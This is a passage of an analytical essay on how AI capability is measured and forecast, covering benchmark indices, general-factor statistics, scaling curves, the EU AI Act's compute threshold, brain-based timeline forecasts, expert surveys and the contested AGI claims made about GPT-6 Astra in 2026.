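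Comparing scores from different set-ups can exaggerate progress. Many reports, including one on the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

That is still an enormous rise in two months. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed scores above 97 percent for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful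 human player on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once the leading models understand how a game works, they play it about as efficiently as people do, so their performance is almost all-or-nothing.

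## Statistics across released models

Outsiders who cannot train trial models can see how released models score on benchmarks. If scores on different benchmarks are correlated across models, a statistician may be able to reduce them to one number per model and extrapolate the trend without first defining intelligence.

### How a capability index works

The research group Epoch AI publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it. No single benchmark suits every model. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is too difficult to separate two early models, and WinoGrande, an older reading test, is too easy to separate two recent ones. An index joins the tests into one long scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

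score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with an α of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A has scores on both, while models B and C have a score on one each.

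| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model B | Not tested (formula gives 95%) | 50% | 3 |
| Model C | 73% | Not tested (formula gives 12%) | 1 |

Model A scored 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one, which puts its capability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. With the easy benchmark's difficulty set at 0, the hard benchmark's is 3. Model B's 50 percent on the hard benchmark then gives it a capability of 3, and model C's 73 percent on the easy one gives it a capability of 1. B is 2 units ahead of C, although they never took the same test.

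Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matched the scores as closely as possible. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. The published index sets them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, but calling it 15 percent more capable would be meaningless because the zero is arbitrary.

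One number per model describes the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with "time horizons", which measure how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI agent can complete about half the time. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

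The exceptions differ by developer. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but they chose one for simplicity and suggest that later versions use several.

An index takes scores as its input, so someone has to extend a trend to place an unbuilt model on the scale.

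### A general factor in model scores

Psychologists have used similar statistics on people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, influenced all the scores. To look for such a factor in AI, a researcher can collect models' scores on a set of tests and calculate how much of the variation a single number per model can account for. If one number determined every score, its share would be 100 percent. With five unrelated tests and a large sample, the share would be about 20 percent.

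*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used far fewer models but followed them over time.

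| Sample | Share of variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | 40 to 50% |
| 591 models, 12 tests (Ilić and Gignac) | 66% |
| 19 models, 5 tests (Krakauer) | 90% |
| The same 19 models, after removing the trend over time | 77% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different statistical methods and tests. Ilić and Gignac also warn that their figure may be too high. All their tests used text, whereas a full set of human intelligence tests would include spatial puzzles. Their tests were also long, which reduces the effect of chance and so raises the correlations. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63.

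The fourth row of the table deals with a more basic problem, the effect of release date. Recent models score higher than early ones on nearly every test, so any two tests will appear related in a sample that covers several years. Krakauer removed this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The general factor became weaker but remained strong.

Differences in budget can still make scores correlated after the time trend is removed. If playing chess and writing French were entirely separate skills, and every company spent on both in proportion to its budget, the richer companies' models would be better at both, so the two scores would be correlated. Shared training data could have a similar effect, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Developers also work to improve their scores on the same well-known tests.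 In a related argument about people, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores will be correlated, even without any general capacity, if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests overlap in the abilities they use.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29 percent of the differences in ability between models if the relationship is linear. Ability rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. However, parameter count is only a rough guide to compute and leaves out the data. To tell whether scores rise together because of a shared capacity or because developers put more resources into every subject, researchers would have to change the training in one subject and see whether scores in the others moved.

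Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure is very weak evidence, because with only four models a single factor usually accounts for more than half of the variation even if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a change.

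He also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, the subtraction itself produces much of this result. When five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, the scores left after removing it add up to about zero, so their average correlation is roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. The grouping of the tests is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with short programming problems.

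A common factor can help a forecaster even if it doesn't cause the scores. If it comes from developers improving every skill at once, it will keep predicting scores as long as they do, but it will fail for a developer who concentrates on one skill or leaves one out. Kimi K3, for example, has good benchmark scores but weak cybersecurity skills. A realist about intelligence would expect such gaps to be rare, while a pluralist would expect them to be common.

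### The comparison with thermometers

People measured temperature for more than a century before they understood what it was, so perhaps capability can be measured first and defined later. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers marked the level of a liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the distance into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, which nobody could check without a better thermometer. The reading also depends on the liquid. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26.

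Physicists made progress in measuring temperature without settling what heat was. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind to find which kind gave the most consistent readings. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures gave similar ones. From 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

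Capability indices pass a version of Regnault's test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with one that uses a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation was 0.95 between scores and 0.97 between rankings. This agreement is good evidence that the indices measure something beyond the choice of tests, although both sets come from the same field and probably favour similar skills.

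Different indices can rank the top models differently. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its own index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, behind Astra, which tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5.

The distances between models are less certain than their order. An index sets those distances by assuming an S-shaped curve, much as a mercury thermometer relies on the assumption that mercury expands evenly. Under this curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. A different curve could change the distances while leaving the order the same. Any answer to whether progress has sped up or slowed down therefore depends partly on the curve, which Ho and colleagues chose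 because it was simple and roughly matched how scores tend to rise.

The parallel is weakest on what made temperature so useful, which is that one number is enough to predict which way heat will flow. Two objects at the same temperature will not heat each other, and each will also be in balance with any third object at that temperature. But two models with the same index can get quite different scores on a third test. Developers also train their models for known benchmarks, and testers replace a benchmark when models get too good at it, whereas better thermometers do not change how water freezes. AI also has no counterpart to the theory that Kelvin used. The history of temperature is a good reason to start measuring capability without a definition, but it does not guarantee that the measurements will lead to a single well-defined quantity.

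### From compute to attainable scores

Released models can also show how capability depends on compute. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed using them in place of trial runs. Their paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, covered about 100 public models. They summarised each model's benchmark scores with a few underlying numbers, which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family of models. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so a forecaster had to know something about the family as well as the compute.

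Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and the best current post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models with any given amount of compute should fall on or below. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the curves reach 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

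Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a curve lasts by fitting it to the models of one period and checking it against those of the next. If the curve still held, about 98 percent of the new models would be on or below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. More new models than expected were above the curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

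The curve did modestly better than a flat line that ignored compute. Across all six benchmarks, the share of models under the curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the flat line. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it is evidence that the relationship between compute and scores can last for a few months, but it does not test a forecast for a model larger than any before it.

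The scores that models of a fixed size can reach have risen as training recipes have improved. At 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on hard competition mathematics rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the improvement came from training small models on much more text, which takes more compute, but no one could have predicted either increase from parameter count.

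Zhang and colleagues also found that three common factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in scores on the six benchmarks, and that only the first rose clearly with compute. This would be expected if the general factor partly reflects spending on compute, but also if more compute produces a real general capacity.

### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

An average score doesn't show where a system fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six self-driving systems, each with an overall success rate of 62.5 percent. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can tell when to trust them. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern.

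Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, predict a system's performance on individual tasks using a method called measurement layouts. They describe what each task demands and infer the system's level of each ability from its past results. As in a capability index, the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to demand. In an index, a benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the scores of models that have taken it, but with measurement layouts a person can rate the demands of a new task before any system has tried it.

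Suppose a system has level 3 at planning and level 1 at reading diagrams, and a new task requires level 2 of each. With the same curve as before, the system has a 73 percent chance of handling the planning and a 27 percent chance of reading the diagrams. If the task requires success at both, and the two outcomes are independent, the chance of completing it is about 20 percent. Someone who averaged the system's abilities to level 2 would predict 50 percent.

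Tešić and colleagues applied the method to a contest in which 23 teams' AI agents faced 51 simulated social scenarios that the teams had not seen. The inferred abilities predicted performance within this set of scenarios. They also showed that the leading entries tended to do well where the scenario did not call for cooperation, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The winner used rules written for particular environments, so a forecaster who took its first place as a sign of social skill would have expected too much of it elsewhere.

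This kind of evaluation helps people decide whether to give an existing system a new task. It requires results from that system, so it cannot forecast the capability of an unbuilt model unless someone first predicts each of that model's abilities. People must also choose which demands to rate, and they won't notice a missing one until a system fails because of it.

### When trends change

Trends in an index can shift when developers change their methods. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Extended to June 2026, the first line reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5, which set a new record that month, scored 162. That difference is almost as large as the gap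 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The error was smaller over a shorter period. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The new trend has also held so far. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it gives a score of about 166 for the end of September, which is what Gemini 4 Argon received. Extending a trend can give accurate forecasts for months and still fail to predict when the trend will next change.

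It is uncertain how much of the acceleration came from the models. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress became nearly twice as fast in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. When they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Many of the benchmarks introduced around then test reasoning in several steps, which reasoning models are trained to do, so the new tests may have made the models' progress appear to accelerate more than it did.

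The index also has no score that corresponds to being able to do a particular job, so an employer has to test for that separately. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported a trial in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do the organisation's jobs. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample, though.

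Google DeepMind, which described its latest model in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), tracks its progress with an internal index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its research even though AI wrote most of its production code. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation. In an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind instead called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Researchers need evidence beyond the index to find out why a model is above the trend, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts because a company can run short of money for compute while AI assistance may keep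 improving.

### Training compute as a legal stand-in for capability

The European Union's AI Act uses compute to decide which general-purpose models need the closest attention. If a developer trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Compute has a practical advantage over any index because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The Act relies on this when it requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

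Compute is a much better guide to the best that developers can do than to how a particular model will perform. Zhang and colleagues' curves are upper limits, and models with similar compute can score very differently depending on their data and post-training. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 illustrate this. The compute figures in the table are estimates that assume six operations per token for each parameter in use, based on numbers published by Meta and DeepSeek. The index scores come from Epoch AI.

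| Model | Training compute | Above the EU threshold? | Epoch index, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | About 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | 129 (125 to 131) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | About 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | 133 (129 to 136) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 | No | 140 (137 to 141) |

Llama 3.1-405B used more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but their intervals on the index overlap. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by giving V3 reasoning training, scores 11 points above Llama. The threshold covers Llama, the weakest of the three models, but not R1, the strongest.

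A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> a year later, and with 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how strongly capability rises with compute, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of models. Plausible values range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. The most advanced models also keep improving, so a model just over the threshold is less and less likely to be among them.

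The Act allows for such errors. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its benchmark results, its number of users and the size and quality of its training data. Some of that evidence exists only after the model has been trained and tested, when a forecast is less useful.

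## Forecasts of human-level AI and the definitions they rest on

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He expected people to keep an advantage longest in jobs with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. Dominitz and Manski quote the passage to show that today's expectations are not new.

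Simon had no agreed definition of intelligence and no way to work out a machine's abilities from its design. His forecast could still be tested because it said computers would be able to do every human job by 1980. They were so far from that in 1980 that the forecast was clearly wrong, even without a precise definition of work.

Later forecasters also had to manage without a theory. Some used the human brain as a yardstick, and others asked experts for their opinions.

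### From the brain to a date

The brain is the only system known to have the full range of human abilities, so one way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much computation the brain performs and when machines will be able to perform as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gives Moravec credit for the hardware forecast. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

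In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith made a new estimate of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. One of his methods counts signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between its cells, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signal per second on average, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match it.

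A machine also has to learn. If a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. Training Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 took almost forty times as many operations, and the model could not do everything a 30-year-old can.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, allowed for machines that learn much less efficiently than people. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She combined several estimates of the compute needed to train it, ranging from one based on a single human lifetime to one based on every animal brain in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations. In a review of her forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026),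 Scott Alexander describes the target as twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, which took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. That puts the target at around 10<sup>35</sup>.

Forecasting when a target will be reached requires a growth rate for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. For example, a training method that gets the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute. Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the first rate and just under one year at the second.

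The table below simplifies the calculation and starts from 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020. The three columns on the right show the case where a machine needs 10<sup>11</sup> times as much computation as a person to learn the same things, which puts the middle row at 10<sup>35</sup>.

| Brain's operations per second | Compute for one lifetime | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Compute for an inefficient learner | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
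|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | Before 2020 | 10<sup>33</sup> | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2022 | 10<sup>35</sup> | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2025 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 2045 | 2034 |

The brain estimates in the first column differ by a factor of 10,000, but the dates on the right differ by only seven years at the slower growth rate and four at the faster one, because exponential growth covers that range quickly. The spread in dates would double if training data grew in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, because compute would then rise with the square of the model's size.

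The assumption about learning efficiency matters much more. It accounts for the twenty-year difference between 2022 and 2042 in the middle row. Researchers cannot determine it by measuring the brain, because it describes a learning algorithm that nobody has written yet.

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the table, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive. She gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 percent chance by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

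### The input that went wrong

Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30 percent a year. The measured rate was about 200 percent, so each operation became three times as useful every year.

Cotra's main source was a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, or progress of 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot work directly on a system that does not exist yet, as they can on a simple benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones, which have more room for improvement. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this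 input than on any other main part of the model.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a good sign for the method, because correcting one or two inputs gives a forecast that looks sensible six years later. But he is comparing 2030 with what people now expect, not with when such a system actually arrives, so the corrected model is still untested.

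The corrected input is also very uncertain. If hardware and spending together grow 3.6-fold a year, Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain from better methods moves the date in the middle row of the table to 2029. The low end of their range, no gain, gives 2042, and the high end, a fiftyfold gain, gives 2025, so the forecast would span 17 years even if the brain's speed were known exactly.

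### Equal compute and an unknown algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks it is a mistake to forecast human-level AI by comparing the computation used by AI systems with the brain's. He points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because nobody knows the details of how either uses it.

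On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Available computing power rises while the amount required falls as knowledge grows, so the two will meet at some point, but a graph of available computing power isn't enough to predict when.

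Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow units generally can't do a thousand-step sequence in the time of one step. He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. These arguments make it plausible that a better design exists, but they don't show when anyone will find it.

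In one of the imagined conversations in Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec argues that if evolution, which has no foresight, needed only 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, engineers with as much computing power should not find human-level AI very hard to build. Yudkowsky replies that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

Cotra's report offers a better defence by treating the calculation as a rough upper limit on the date. By the time developers can afford one brute-force route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. An unknown algorithm could then only bring the date forward. This defence works only if the brute-force route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT, trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's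 level.

Later events count against that suspicion. Developers kept the transformer, made it larger and went far beyond GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected, only a change of pace around 2024, when models began to use more computation before answering. This is an imperfect test, because developers also added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which he had not included. His view that Cotra's median was too late has held up better, as has his main point about equal compute. Developers passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training compute in about 2023, and the resulting systems could not do everything a person learns to do in thirty years.

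### Extrapolating from present skills

Forecasters who distrust the brain comparison might instead start from what AI can do now. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this works for tasks AI systems already do passably but fails for tasks they cannot do at all.

He gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had progressed towards human abilities in twenty years, extended the trend and concluded that reaching them would take another century or more. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify rules for every contingency. This soon proved wrong, because neural networks can learn their own rules. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do at the time did not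 mention answering questions, writing programs or doing mathematics.

Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by 0.7 percent over ten years. The calculation, in round numbers, goes like this:

1. Language models could affect about 20 percent of work, measured by wages.
2. Automating it would be worth the cost in about 23 percent of those cases, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work.
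3. Costs on that work would fall by about 15 percent, so the same money would buy 17.6 percent more of it.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives a gain of about 0.8 percent.

Erdil considers this reasonable for a somewhat better version of 2024's language models. If systems learn to do other kinds of work, the first number is too low, and the calculation gives no way to tell by how much.

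For tasks that AI cannot yet do, he again uses the brain, this time as proof that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 10<sup>24</sup> training operations and a lifetime of data are enough, given a good learning algorithm. Developers already have those resources for most tasks, so he concludes that they lack the algorithm. He thereby concedes Yudkowsky's point that compute alone doesn't produce a mind, and his forecast becomes an estimate of how long it will take to find the algorithm.

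Erdil estimates that AI development has used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations in total so far, and that evolution could have used at most 10<sup>45</sup> to find the brain's algorithm. He guesses that success is equally likely at every order of magnitude in between. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16 to 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets 10 percent, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

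Spreading the probability evenly expresses ignorance, and a different spread would give a different answer. The argument is more useful for predicting which abilities will come first. Erdil expected AI to do well early where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially good algorithms. He therefore thought scientific reasoning was more exposed to automation than vision and movement. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath by September 2026. That fits his expectation, although mathematics is only one part of science.

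### One survey with two dates

Experts can draw on knowledge of the field that no model captures, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked them about human-level AI in two ways.

| What machines would have to do better and more cheaply than people | Year with a 50 percent chance, 2022 survey | Year with a 50 percent chance, 2023 survey |
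|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than a surgeon can, they can do the surgeon's job. Automating every occupation should therefore become feasible no later than automating every task, yet the researchers' forecast for occupations is 69 years later. Slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, with instructions to ignore whether anyone would use it.

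The order of the questions may partly explain the difference. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who reads the words "every task". Whatever the cause, a newspaper could report either date as the expert view and accurately describe what the survey found.

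The forecasts also moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations between two surveys a year apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Opinions that shift this much after one product are weak evidence about the 2040s and even weaker evidence about the next century. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most of the discussion was about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

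### A definition with a score

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People can check a forecast of AGI only if it comes with a test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10 percent of the score. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists have built up from a century of tests on people, and the researchers adapt human tests to score them.

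GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5's weakest ability was storing new long-term memories, for which it got nothing.

A score lets a forecaster extrapolate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by about one percentage point a month. At that pace it would reach 100 percent in early 2029. Unlike most predictions about AGI, this one could be proved wrong by a known date, but it rests on only two data points, and the last abilities to arrive may be the hardest.

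Somebody has to choose the weights, an objection that also applies to formal definitions of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. A person who could not form new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90 percent and still be unable to learn a new job. An evaluator could instead require a minimum score in every ability. GPT-5 would then be no closer to passing than GPT-4 on its weakest ability.

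Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. A model with a notebook it can search may pass a memory test without having learned anything the way a person does. The definition sets the standard at the level of an adult, and adults use notebooks too, so it isn't obvious whether the notebook should count.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

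Brockman had also been vague about which model crossed the line. According to Bu Shuqing (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, he said in an interview recorded before the launch that he thought most people's threshold would be met by the previous model, Astra or the next one.

Three days after the launch, in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, but he did not define AGI. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and make it worth a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers would accept that definition of AGI.

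NVIDIA made the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for a test of his claim that AGI has arrived, though it doesn't make him wrong. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

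Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, finds no definition in either man's statement. The Next Web says he was using OpenAI's phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans. Either way, he did not name a test that Astra had passed.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked what that phrase means in practice: smarter than which humans, at what, and with which tools? OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same model could meet this definition in one country but not in another. She told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the public evidence did not show that Astra was AGI, because no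 definition was stable enough to judge it by.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to a list of ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up earlier. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

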